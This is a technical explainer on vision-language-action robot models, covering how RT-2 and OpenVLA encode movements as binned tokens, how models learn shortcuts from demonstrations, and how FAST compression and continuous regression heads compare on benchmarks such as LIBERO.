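# Vision-language-action models for robot control: action tokens, learned shortcuts and testing before deployment

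## What a vision-language-action model is and how it learns

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Google DeepMind introduced the term in July 2023 with RT-2, which it built by training an existing image-and-text network to produce robot commands. Many companies have since adopted the design, including Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia (Construction Physics, *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*).

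VLA models learn mostly by copying recorded demonstrations. In these recordings, the right movement often correlates with details irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the counter or the usual place of an object, and a model can learn to depend on them. It then fails when those details change, or carries out a familiar task when the instruction asks for another. One suspected cause is that the first VLA models encode actions as tokens from a language model's vocabulary.

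### One control cycle

Suppose a robot arm stands at a kitchen counter and someone types "put the spoon on the towel". The software takes a picture of the counter, wraps the instruction in a question (in RT-2, "what action should the robot take to", followed by the task) and passes both to the model. The model outputs one small movement, specifying how to shift and rotate the gripper and how far to open or close it. RT-2 writes this as a short string of numbers. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the software sends it to the model with the same question. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, a task of this size can take dozens of rounds before the model outputs a special command that ends the episode.

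Engineers call this closed-loop control, because each movement changes the picture from which the model computes the next one. If the spoon slides when the gripper touches it, the next picture shows its new position and the arm can follow. RT-2's input consists of the camera image and the text, with no list of earlier movements (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, *RT-2*, 2023), so the image also has to show how far the task has got. For example, the arm should go down to the counter for the spoon, or across to the towel if the image shows the spoon already in the gripper.

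The loop was slow at first. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), ran on cloud computers and produced one to three actions per second. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five actions per second. Understanding AI gives 50 per second as the ideal.

### Learning from demonstrations

In robotics, a policy is a function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. A VLA model is a policy built from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text that answers in text. A VLM handles text as tokens, each a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and converts an image into a series of numerical codes that it processes alongside the tokens. Nearly all VLMs are transformers, a type of network that passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers and predicts the next token. Inside each layer, attention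 computes how much each element of the sequence should draw on the others. Training determines whether, when the network produces a movement for the spoon task, attention gives most weight to the part of the image that shows the spoon or to the edge of the counter.

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished network on a smaller, more specialised set of data. For a VLA model the data are demonstrations: a person steers the arm by remote control while software records the image, the instruction and the action at every step. Training the model to reproduce the recorded actions is imitation learning. For a model that outputs tokens, the procedure looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

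−log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)

over all recorded steps, where o is the image, ℓ the instruction, a the action the person took, and π_θ(a | o, ℓ) the probability that the model gives to that action. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs 4.6. Language models train on the same loss when they learn to predict the next word. No term in it stands for the spoon, the towel or the success of the task. The loss falls whenever the model predicts the recorded movement better, whichever part of the input the prediction rests on.

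### Why builders start from a vision-language model

Robot data is scarce. To collect it for RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, Google ran 13 robots for 17 months in an office kitchen setting, which produced a little over 130,000 demonstrations, according to Understanding AI. The strongest VLMs train on billions of images and tokens from the web, and Brohan and colleagues thought robot data was unlikely to match that amount in the near future. Karol Hausman, a member of the RT-2 team who now heads the start-up Physical Intelligence, says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that nobody can download robot actions from the internet, so his company has to create them. Some firms are trying video of people at work as a substitute. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims in its own announcement to have pretrained a model on more than a million hours of video shot from a human point of view.

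A VLM brings knowledge of objects and words that no robot dataset contains. In one RT-2 trial, the researchers set a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of three celebrities and typed "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The arm took the can to the right photograph, although, as Hausman told Understanding AI, Swift had never appeared in the robot data. Brohan and colleagues report that the model applied its movements to new objects and phrases, but that the movements stayed within the range of the robot data.

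The model learns what a spoon looks like from web data and how to move an arm from the demonstrations. It also has to connect the two, so that the word "spoon" sends the gripper to wherever the spoon is. It has to learn this connection largely during fine-tuning, from the demonstrations, which are scarcer than the web data.

### From RT-1 to the models of late 2026

RT-1 (2022) was a 35-million-parameter transformer that Google designed for robots from the outset. In March 2023 the company presented PaLM-E, a 12-billion-parameter VLM that wrote commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", for a second, smaller model to carry out. RT-2 dropped the second model and had the VLM output the movements itself. The term "vision-language-action model" has since broadened. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any system that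 generates actions from visual and linguistic input and builds on a large vision or language model, which includes PaLM-E. Questions about action tokens concern the narrower sense, a VLM adapted to output the robot's actions directly.

RT-2's robot data came from one company. Later in 2023, a collaboration of 21 institutions released *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), which became the field's common source of training data. It pools 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and contains more than a million trajectories (recordings of individual attempts) from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and quadrupeds. Most of the recorded skills are variants of picking something up and putting it down. The team retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine robot arms and found that the resulting models could outperform policies trained only on data from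 the robot under test.

To make such different recordings usable together, O'Neill and colleagues chose one camera view per dataset and converted every action into seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. They did not align the coordinate frames, and the numbers represent positions in some datasets and velocities in others. The same seven numbers can therefore produce quite different motions on two robots. Training on this mixture rewards a model for basing its output partly on how the robot and its surroundings look, since the picture is often the best clue to what the numbers mean.

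OpenVLA (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model, applied the RT-2 recipe to data from Open X-Embodiment. Its makers published the weights (the trained parameters) so that other laboratories could fine-tune it and study its internal workings. Physical Intelligence, which Hausman founded with four other members of the RT-2 team and two outsiders, followed with π0 in October 2024. To avoid RT-2's slow and jerky motion, the company's models produce an action chunk of up to 50 movements at once by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into continuous actions in several small steps. The company released π0.5 with open weights in 2025, and Construction Physics describes it as widely used. In April 2026, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor. The company says that this model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms although it had no demonstrations of folding on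 those arms, and *Physical Intelligence* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) repeats the claim. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025) is an open model for humanoid robots.

Google later developed *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a VLA model derived from the general-purpose Gemini 2.0. Version 1.5, which Google DeepMind (2025) released that September, generates intermediate reasoning before it outputs an action and works with a separate VLM that makes plans. In July 2026, Gemini Robotics 2 extended control to the whole body of a humanoid robot.

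It is hard to tell which model leads in late 2026 because the likeliest candidates do not appear in the same tests. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google's head of robotics, Parada (2026), called the 10 November version the company's most capable VLA model. Google reports a success rate 30 to 100% higher than the previous version's in laboratory tests and 96% success in assembling car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which cites Ars Technica. Only partner companies have access to the model. Physical Intelligence and the start-up Generalist both opened waiting lists for their newest models on 13 October, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. Customers of such services send in images and get actions back but cannot access the weights, so outside researchers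 who want to find shortcuts in the network itself have to use the older open models.

Public comparisons of robot policies are incomplete. *RoboArena* (2025) ranks policies through paired trials on real robots, starting with 612 comparisons of seven policies at seven universities. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* warns that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and that some high rankings are based on few trials. NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard covers 120 tasks but omits Gemini Robotics and π0.7. Its top two systems use a language model as an agent and have success rates of 86.0% and 57.1%. The best VLA model, BiMind v0.5, is fourth at 49.2%. The open models that researchers study most do much worse, with π0.5 at 28.0%, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 at 7.2% and π0 at 5.0%. Companies' claims about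 the newest VLA models may well be accurate, but nobody has yet tested those models against these systems under the same conditions.

### LIBERO

Much of the research on VLA models uses a cheaper benchmark called LIBERO. It dates from 2023 and consists of simulated household tasks for a single robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations for each task. Researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each.

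| Suite | What differs between the tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | where the target object lies | move the bowl between the plate and the ramekin onto the plate |
| Object | which object to pick up | put the soup can in the basket |
| Goal | what to do with the same objects in the same layout | open the drawer, or put the bowl on the stove |
| Long | several steps in a row, in various scenes | put both the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket |

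Researchers usually fine-tune a model on a suite's demonstrations, run it on the same ten tasks with the objects in slightly different starting positions, and report the success rate. A high score shows that the model can repeat known tasks in known scenes. Goal is the only suite in which all ten tasks begin from essentially the same picture, so a model needs the instruction to tell them apart. In the other suites, a model can identify the task from the objects or their layout.

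### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and the claim about action tokens

A person with five keys on a ring may learn to open the front door with the key next to the red tag. The tag is beside the right key every day, but the lock depends only on the shape of the blade. The link between tag and key is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a cue and an action that the task does not require. Reaching for the key beside the tag is a shortcut, a learned rule that relies on this link and fails when the link breaks, for instance if somebody reorders the keys.

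Suppose a robot's demonstrations of "put the spoon on the towel" all show the spoon at the left end of the counter. A policy that sends the gripper to the spoon and one that sends it to the left end of the counter have the same imitation loss. They also look identical in a test with the spoon in its usual place. When the spoon is on the right, the second policy still reaches left and misses it.

The data alone would be enough to explain such a failure, but the claim about action tokens puts part of the blame on the output format. Brohan and colleagues stress that RT-2 uses all of its weights for both language and robot tasks, and it predicts a movement the same way it predicts the next word of a caption. A caption model learns which words tend to accompany which pictures. According to the hypothesis, if action tokens share the vocabulary and training loss used for words, they become tied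 to the visual cues that accompanied them in the demonstrations, even cues that are irrelevant to the task. Training a policy that outputs continuous numbers on the same recordings would test this. If it picks up the same cues to the same degree, the tokens are not the cause.

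## How a robot movement becomes a string of tokens

RT-2 outputs every movement as a string of eight whole numbers. The first is a flag for continuing or ending the episode. The next three give the change in the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, the three after that give its rotation about those axes, and the last gives the opening of the gripper. Position and rotation are changes from the arm's current pose, so the same string shifts the gripper by the same distance wherever it starts. Brohan and colleagues took this format from RT-1 and added a way to write it in the vocabulary of a model that already produced text.

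### Dividing a movement into bins

A language model chooses each token from a finite list, but a gripper can move any distance within the arm's range. RT-2 therefore divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255, and keeps only the bin number. If the gripper can move up to 50 mm in either direction in one step, the range is 100 mm and each bin is 100/256, or about 0.39 mm, wide.

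For a quantity v that lies between a lowest value m and a highest value M, the width of a bin is w = (M − m)/256 and the number of the bin is

k = ⌊(v − m)/w⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. To turn the number back into a movement, the software can take the middle of the bin, m + (k + ½)w.

Suppose the arm at the kitchen counter is approaching the spoon and should move 12 mm forward, 8 mm to the right and 20 mm down, turn the gripper by 6° about the vertical axis and hold it 80% open. In this example, the range is ±5 cm for each shift, ±15° for each rotation and 0 to 100% for the gripper opening, and a flag of 1 means that the episode continues.

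| Part of the action | Intended value | Number in the string | Value after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | continue | 1 | continue |
| Shift in x | +12.0 mm | 158 | +11.9 mm |
| Shift in y | −8.0 mm | 107 | −8.0 mm |
| Shift in z | −20.0 mm | 76 | −20.1 mm |
| Rotation about x | 0° | 128 | +0.06° |
| Rotation about y | 0° | 128 | +0.06° |
| Rotation about z | +6.0° | 179 | +6.04° |
| Gripper opening | 80% | 204 | 79.9% |

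The shift in x gives (12 + 50)/0.390625 = 158.7, which rounds down to 158. Decoding 158 gives −50 + 158.5 × 0.390625 = 11.9 mm. The whole action becomes "1 158 107 76 128 128 179 204". The error in a shift is never more than half a bin, about 0.2 mm, which hardly matters for picking up a spoon. Because 256 is even, zero falls on the border between bins 127 and 128, so an instruction not to rotate is decoded as a rotation of 0.06°.

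The RT-2 paper gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as a possible string. This string has seven numbers, but the template just above it has eight fields. Brohan and colleagues left the example unchanged in the Conference on Robot Learning version. In Google DeepMind's website announcement, team members Yevgen Chebotar and Tianhe Yu give the same string with an eighth number, 217, for the gripper.

### Giving the bins a place in the vocabulary

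VLMs are often trained on questions about images and their answers, so Brohan and colleagues put the robot data into the same form. The input is the camera image and a question, written between "Q:" and "A:", asking what the robot should do. The answer is the string of numbers.

RT-2 used two VLMs as backbones. PaLI-X, a Google model with up to 55 billion parameters, already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so bin 158 became the token "158". PaLM-E had no such tokens, so RT-2 reassigned the 256 tokens that occurred least often in text to represent the bin numbers. Neither backbone needed new layers or parameters.

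The network can still output a word instead of an action, because at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "A:", a word such as "the" will have some small probability, but a robot cannot execute it. When the prompt asks for an action, RT-2's software therefore samples only from the valid action tokens, a restriction known as constrained decoding. For ordinary questions about images, it samples from the full vocabulary.

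The restriction makes every output executable, because each bin number corresponds to a movement. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) counts this among the advantages of binning, since some later encodings can produce strings that do not decode into any action. An executable movement may still not be sensible. If someone asks for a spoon and there is none on the counter, the model can only move the arm or end the episode, because it cannot reply that it sees no spoon.

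The model generates the eight tokens for each movement one after another, which is part of the reason RT-2 was slow. The largest version produced 1 to 3 movements per second, or 8 to 24 tokens, and the smaller one produced about 5 movements per second, or about 40 tokens.

### What the training loss rewards

The imitation loss, −log π_θ(a | o, ℓ), treats the action a as a single object. For RT-2, a is a string of tokens a₁ to a₈, and the probability of the string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss for one recorded step therefore becomes a sum:

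L = −Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | o, ℓ, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to 8.

This sum is called next-token cross-entropy. Each term depends on the image, the instruction and the earlier numbers in the string, so the model can use the shift in x when it predicts the shift in y.

Each term in the loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct bin. Suppose the person in the demonstration moved the arm by an amount in bin 158. Network A gives bin 158 a probability of 0.6 and bin 159 the remaining 0.4. Network B also gives bin 158 a probability of 0.6 but puts the remaining 0.4 on bin 58. The loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, for both. If the software samples from these probabilities, A misses by 0.4 mm in four steps out of ten, and B misses by 39 mm just as often. A loss based on the squared distance would average 0.06 mm² for A and 610 mm² for B.

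The corrections that the network receives during training also do not depend on how far a wrong bin is from the right one. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong bin's score equals the probability that the network currently gives to that bin, so training lowers the scores of bins 159 and 58 by the same amount if they are equally probable.

A network can still learn that bins 158 and 159 are neighbours, because people never repeat a movement exactly, so similar pictures are paired with slightly different bins in the recordings. PaLI-X may also have learned something about the order of numbers from text, whereas the rare tokens of PaLM-E had no numerical order before robot training. Treating all wrong bins alike also has a benefit. If half of the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises squared error predicts the average and drives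 the gripper into the cup. Cross-entropy lets the network give each side a probability of one half.

A model's exact-match rate can fall while more of its predictions land close to the recorded actions. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) reports this for a version of OpenVLA with further fine-tuning on artificially varied instructions. Compared with the original model, the share of predictions in exactly the right bin fell slightly, while the share within five bins rose clearly. The paper interprets this as a gain in robustness. Agreement with recordings does not establish that the robot completes more tasks, but the result suggests that the exact-match rate is a poor measure of how well an arm will move.

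### Co-fine-tuning on web data

A VLM that trains only on robot data for long enough may lose some of what it knew about the world. Brohan and colleagues therefore used co-fine-tuning, in which every training batch mixes robot data with the web data the VLM originally trained on. A batch might include a photograph paired with a caption and a picture of the kitchen counter paired with a string of eight numbers, and the same loss applies to both.

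The web data is far larger than the robot data. Most of the web data came from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion image-text pairs in 109 languages. The team kept the tenth of these pairs in which image and text matched best. The robot data covered 735 instructions, 337 of which asked the robot to move one object near another. The team sampled robot examples more often because they would otherwise hardly ever appear in a batch. They made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E.

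Co-fine-tuning shows the model many objects and scenes that the robot never encountered, but it adds no robot demonstrations. If the spoon was always on the left in the robot data, it is still on the left in every training example whose answer is a movement.

### What RT-2 achieved in 2023

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials, mostly on a mobile robot with a single arm. They compared RT-2 with RT-1 and with three systems that fed the output of other pretrained vision models into an RT-1 network. In two of these, VC-1 and R3M supplied general-purpose image features, and in the third, MOO used a VLM to mark the target object in the image. All of them trained on the same robot data.

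The first part of the evaluation used more than 200 tasks from the training data, with changes in object position, time of day and robot position. The second used more than 280 tasks with new objects, backgrounds or environments, each in an easy and a hard version. For example, a kitchen sink was an easy new environment and an office desk with monitors was a hard one. The table gives success rates in per cent.

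| Model | Known tasks | New objects (easy / hard) | New backgrounds (easy / hard) | New environments (easy / hard) | Average of new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 45 | 32 / 14 | 13 / 9 | 0 / 2 | 12 |
| VC-1 | 63 | 34 / 10 | 13 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 / 43 | 71 / 9 | 26 / 14 | 32 |
| MOO | 75 | 58 / 48 | 38 / 41 | 19 / 3 | 35 |
| RT-2 on PaLI-X, 55 billion | 91 | 70 / 62 | 96 / 48 | 63 / 35 | 62 |
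| RT-2 on PaLM-E, 12 billion | 93 | 84 / 76 | 75 / 71 | 36 / 33 | 62 |

On known tasks, RT-2 was no better than RT-1, a network less than a thousandth the size of the largest RT-2, but RT-2 did better when something in the scene was new. The result for PaLM-E calls for some caution because Google had pretrained that model partly on robot images for planning questions, and some of those images may resemble the test scenes. None of the planning examples included the robot's movements.

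A further set of trials tested knowledge that could only have come from the web. The robot had to move an apple to the cup of the same colour, a banana near the sum of two plus one, or a can to the person with glasses. RT-2 on PaLI-X succeeded in 60% of these trials and RT-2 on PaLM-E in 40%, compared with 17% for RT-1 and 11% for VC-1. The PaLM-E version did better than the PaLI-X version only on tasks involving arithmetic or company logos.

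To find out where the improvement came from, the team varied the size and the training of the PaLI-X version. With 5 billion parameters and no pretraining, the model succeeded in 9% of trials under new conditions. Fine-tuning a pretrained model of the same size on robot data alone raised this to 42%, and co-fine-tuning raised it to 44%. At 55 billion parameters, fine-tuning gave 52% and co-fine-tuning 63%.

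Brohan and colleagues conclude that co-fine-tuning improves generalisation at either size, but the evidence is much stronger at 55 billion parameters. At 5 billion, the overall gain is two points, with large changes in both directions. Success with easy new objects rose from 24 to 60%, while success against hard new backgrounds fell from 50 to 29%. The team ran each instruction between one and five times, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Pretraining has a far larger effect than co-fine-tuning, too large for noise to plausibly explain.

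Every model in these trials predicted discrete actions, since RT-1 uses the same bins as RT-2 and the other three systems pass their features to an RT-1 network. The results therefore support starting from a pretrained VLM, but they do not test the token format. A version of RT-2 with continuous outputs might have done as well or better.

In a separate simulation, where an arm pushes blocks around a table, the team wrote movements more simply, as two whole numbers between −10 and +10. A 3-billion-parameter model using this encoding succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 77% for the best earlier system. The approach evidently does not depend on exactly 256 bins.

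### How OpenVLA adopted the scheme

Google did not release RT-2, and most outside research on action tokens has used OpenVLA instead. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the model combines the language model Llama 2 with two pretrained image networks and was trained on 970,000 robot trajectories. It outputs seven tokens per movement because it omits RT-2's flag for ending the episode.

OpenVLA also sets the range of the bins differently. RT-2's bins span the smallest to the largest value in the training data, so one extreme value can widen them all. If almost all shifts lie within ±5 cm but one faulty recording contains a jump of 50 cm, a symmetrical range has to stretch to ±50 cm, and each bin becomes 3.9 mm wide. OpenVLA's bins divide the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles, so a few extreme values don't make the bins wider.

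Llama's vocabulary has only 100 spare places for new tokens, too few for 256 bins, so the developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens, as had been done for PaLM-E. Later projects have done the same with other language models. For example, *Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (2025) reuses the rarest tokens of Alibaba's Qwen.

A more important difference from RT-2 is that OpenVLA was fine-tuned only on robot data, with no web data. The developers computed the loss only on the action tokens. They made 27 passes through the data, compared with the usual one or two for language models, because performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the action tokens correctly. The model produced about six movements per second on a single consumer graphics card.

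Across 29 tasks on two types of robot, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, the 55-billion-parameter RT-2 that O'Neill and colleagues had retrained on data from several robots. RT-2-X did better on tasks with unfamiliar objects and with concepts from the web. The OpenVLA paper attributes this to RT-2-X's larger web pretraining and to its co-fine-tuning on robot and web data. The two models also differ in size, backbone and robot data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of co-fine-tuning, and the paper lists the value of training on both kinds of data as an open question.

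In a preliminary experiment relevant to the suspicion about action tokens, they trained several VLMs on the same robot data to predict actions and tested the resulting policies at a toy sink. With one object in the scene, the backbones LLaVA and IDEFICS-1 did about equally well. With several objects, where the policy had to find the one named in the instruction, LLaVA's success rate was 35 percentage points higher. The choice of backbone can therefore greatly affect how well a model follows instructions, even when all the models represent actions as tokens.

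Binning is still common. *FAST* (2025), which proposes a compressed encoding, calls binning the most commonly used approach, and *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) describes it as simple and widely used. *BiCAT* (2026) counts RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA as early designs and lists several newer encodings. The main reason to replace binning is that it produces long token sequences. A chunk of 50 movements with seven numbers each takes 350 tokens, which makes the scheme slow and hard to train at high control rates.

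### What words and actions share

RT-2 uses the same weights for words and actions, so the parameters that help to produce the word "spoon" in a caption also help to produce the number 158 in an action. Both outputs come from one vocabulary, and training uses the same loss for both. A single answer can contain words and actions. In one experiment, Brohan and colleagues briefly trained RT-2 to write a plan before the movement. For the instruction "I'm hungry", one training example read "Plan: pick rxbar chocolate", followed by eight numbers.

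The same symbol can mean different things in text and in a movement. In a caption, "158" might be a price or a house number. In the worked example, it means a shift of 11.9 mm if it is second in the string, a rotation of 3.6° if fifth and a gripper opening of 62% if last. OpenVLA likewise uses the same 256 tokens for all seven parts of a movement, as *SCALE* (2026) notes, so only a token's position in the string shows which part it describes. The meaning can also depend on the robot. O'Neill and colleagues rescaled each dataset's actions before binning them, then reversed the scaling for the robot in use. On an arm with a range of ±10 cm, the token that meant 11.9 mm would mean 23.8 mm.

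Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, describe fine-tuning as relearning, in which tokens that used to represent English come to represent movements. They repeat a comparison with moving an arm by saying aloud which muscles should contract. When robot training begins, a VLM does not associate "158" with moving the gripper 12 mm forward. It has to learn that association from the demonstrations, and if a red tray was in view whenever the recorded number was 158, the model can learn to predict the number partly from the tray.

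## Compressed tokens and continuous action heads

Binning works for a robot that receives a few commands per second, as RT-2's did, but it fails at the 20 to 50 commands per second that folding a shirt requires. Some developers now compress a movement into fewer tokens before training. Others give the network an action head that outputs continuous numbers. Several recent models train on tokens but use continuous outputs to control the robot.

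### Why binning fails at high control rates

An arm moves smoothly, so consecutive commands become more alike as the interval between them gets shorter. Suppose the arm gradually speeds up as it reaches for the spoon. At 5 commands per second, the bin numbers for the forward shift might be 150, 152, 154 and 156. At 50 commands per second, the same motion gives 150 five times, then 151 five times, and so on. A model that ignores the image and gives a probability of 0.8 to the previous number and 0.2 to the next higher one has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 5.5 for a uniform guess among 256 bins. Using the image can lower the loss by 0.50 at most, and by even less at higher control rates.

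*FAST* explains more generally that a model trained to predict the next token learns from the new information that token adds to the earlier ones. For a smooth movement, that information approaches zero as the control rate rises. During training, the earlier tokens come from the recording, so copying them nearly always gives the correct next token. When the robot acts, they come from the model, so a model that has learned to copy repeats its first movement.

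A small experiment in the same paper isolates the effect. The researchers generated four random points and trained a small transformer to predict the smooth curve (a cubic spline) through them, with each value on the curve written as one of 256 bins. They varied the number of timesteps sampled from each curve between 25 and 800. The model predicted the curve well at low sampling rates, but the error rose steeply as the rate increased, until the model copied the first value. The curves were equally complex at every rate, so the data cannot explain the failure. With compressed tokens, the error stayed low at every rate.

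Real robot data shows a similar pattern. OpenVLA learned well from datasets recorded at low control rates but had trouble with DROID, a large collection of demonstrations recorded at 15 commands per second. In the FAST paper's trials, policies trained on binned actions made no progress on clearing a table at 20 commands per second or folding a T-shirt at 50.

The action format encourages copying as a shortcut. The cue for copying is the model's own previous output, but the claim about action tokens is about visual cues such as a red tray.

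### How FAST compresses a movement

FAST (Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization) encodes a whole action chunk at once, usually one second of movement. It first rescales each part of the action so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses, to each part separately. The transform rewrites a series of values as a sum of cosine waves, with slow waves describing the overall shape of the movement and fast ones describing sudden changes.

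For a chunk of H values a₀ to a_{H−1}, the weight of wave k is

C_k = s_k Σₙ aₙ cos(πk(2n + 1)/2H), with n running from 0 to H − 1,

where s₀ = √(1/H) and s_k = √(2/H) for all other k. These factors make the transform orthonormal, so that the squares of the weights add up to the same total as the squares of the original values.

Suppose a chunk contains four forward shifts that grow steadily from 0.2 to 0.8. Wave 0 is constant, and its weight is half the sum of the values, or 1.00. Wave 1 falls from the start of the chunk to the end, so the rising values give it a negative weight. FAST multiplies the weights by a scale, normally 10, and rounds the results to whole numbers.

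| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Normalised chunk | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| After the cosine transform | 1.00, −0.45, 0, −0.03 |
| Multiplied by 10 and rounded | 10, −4, 0, 0 |
| After decoding | 0.24, 0.39, 0.61, 0.76 |

The method loses information when it rounds. The largest error here is 0.04, or about 2 mm if the range is ±5 cm, whereas binning was never off by more than 0.2 mm. A scale of 100 would give 100, −45, 0 and −3, which decode to within about 0.002 of the original values, but larger and more varied numbers are harder to compress. *FAST* reports that, at the default settings, the method's error on real robot data is comparable to binning's.

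The next step puts the rounded weights for all parts of the action into one list, with the slowest waves first. If the vertical shift in the example had the weights −6, 2, 0 and 0, the list would begin with 10, −6, −4, 2 and end with four zeros. The model therefore predicts the rough shape of the whole movement before any detail. The researchers found that this order made the robot's behaviour more stable.

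Finally, byte-pair encoding, which is also used to build language models' vocabularies, shortens the list by repeatedly merging a frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new one. A run of four zeros can become a single token, and so can a common combination such as "10, −6". The standard vocabulary has 1,024 tokens. Merging loses no information. To recover the movement, the software reverses the steps.

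The savings grow with the control rate, as these averages for one second of movement show.

| Dataset | Numbers per command | Commands per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Shirt folding, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST needs roughly 30 tokens per arm for a second of movement in most of these datasets, which suggests that the count depends more on the complexity of the motion than on the control rate. With these tokens, policies learned both table clearing and shirt folding, which they had failed to learn with binning. FAST also clearly improved OpenVLA on shirt folding, so the benefit is not limited to one backbone. Policies trained without byte-pair encoding did worse, but still better than those trained with binning. The researchers attribute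 the drop to long runs of zeros, which add little to training and slow the model down.

The byte-pair vocabulary is the only part of FAST that must be learned from data. The team released FAST+, a version trained on about a million one-second action chunks from many kinds of robot, so that other laboratories could skip this step. It performed about as well as vocabularies fitted to individual datasets.

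FAST is still slow at generating actions while the robot is running. On the same graphics card, a version of π0 with FAST needs about 750 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk, compared with 100 milliseconds for the ordinary π0, which outputs continuous actions. The FAST version is slower because it generates 30 to 60 tokens one after another, each with the full 2-billion-parameter language model. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that the FAST version took twice as long as a newer hybrid model to clear a table. The delay is worse for robots with more joints. *FASTer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two seconds of whole-body motion require 150 to 200 FAST tokens, which take about three seconds to generate.

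### Tokenizers that learn their own code

Several newer tokenizers replace the cosine transform, which is a fixed formula, with a neural network that learns how to compress movements. An encoder turns the chunk into a list of numbers, and the tokenizer replaces this list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The index of that entry is the token. In residual quantisation, a second codebook encodes the error left by the first, a third encodes the remaining error, and so on, so the first token gives a rough movement and later ones refine it. Liu and colleagues use residual quantisation in FASTer, which always produces the same number of tokens and predicts them in blocks to save time.

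Developers usually judge such a tokenizer by how closely its decoded movements match the originals. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 learned tokenizers and found that a large reconstruction error reliably led to poor control, but a small one did not guarantee good control. Among the more accurate designs, larger errors were associated with somewhat higher success on three simulated tasks. One reason is that policies often produce token sequences that never occurred in the demonstrations, and ordinary training does not teach the tokenizer to decode these into sensible movements. Training tokenizers to tolerate altered tokens and produce codes that are easier to predict raised a VLA policy's success rate on LIBERO by 21.8 percentage points.

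*ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Two demonstrations of the same grasp may differ by a few millimetres because the object has moved, and compression can shrink or reverse that difference even if it keeps each movement close to the original. The ActionPiece tokenizer learns to match the similarity between codes to the similarity between movements. It scored 94.8% on LIBERO and 68.8% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes in seven ways that the training data does not cover. With the same backbone and training, the best competing tokenizer scored 1.1 points lower on LIBERO and 4.5 points lower on LIBERO-Plus. The choice of tokenizer therefore seems to matter somewhat more when the scene changes, although even the best one scored 26 points lower on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO.

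### Direct regression

The simplest way to avoid tokens is to output the movement as numbers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) converts OpenVLA to this approach and calls the result OpenVLA-OFT. The original model generates seven tokens per movement, one at a time, so a chunk of eight movements would take 56 passes through the language model. OpenVLA-OFT instead receives 56 empty slots alongside the image and instruction and fills them all in a single pass, in which each slot can use information from every other. A small network at the end converts the result into continuous values. Training minimises the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded values, which, unlike cross-entropy, depends on how far off a prediction is.

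The researchers changed one component at a time, so their results show which changes produced the improvement. Success rates are averages over the four LIBERO suites, and speed is measured in movements per second.

| Version of OpenVLA | Success on LIBERO | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one token at a time | 76.5% | 4.2 |
| Chunks of eight in a single pass, still in bins | 90.2% | 108.8 |
| The same with continuous values and L1 loss | 95.3% | 109.7 |
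| The same with continuous values from 50 diffusion steps | 95.4% | 4.2 |

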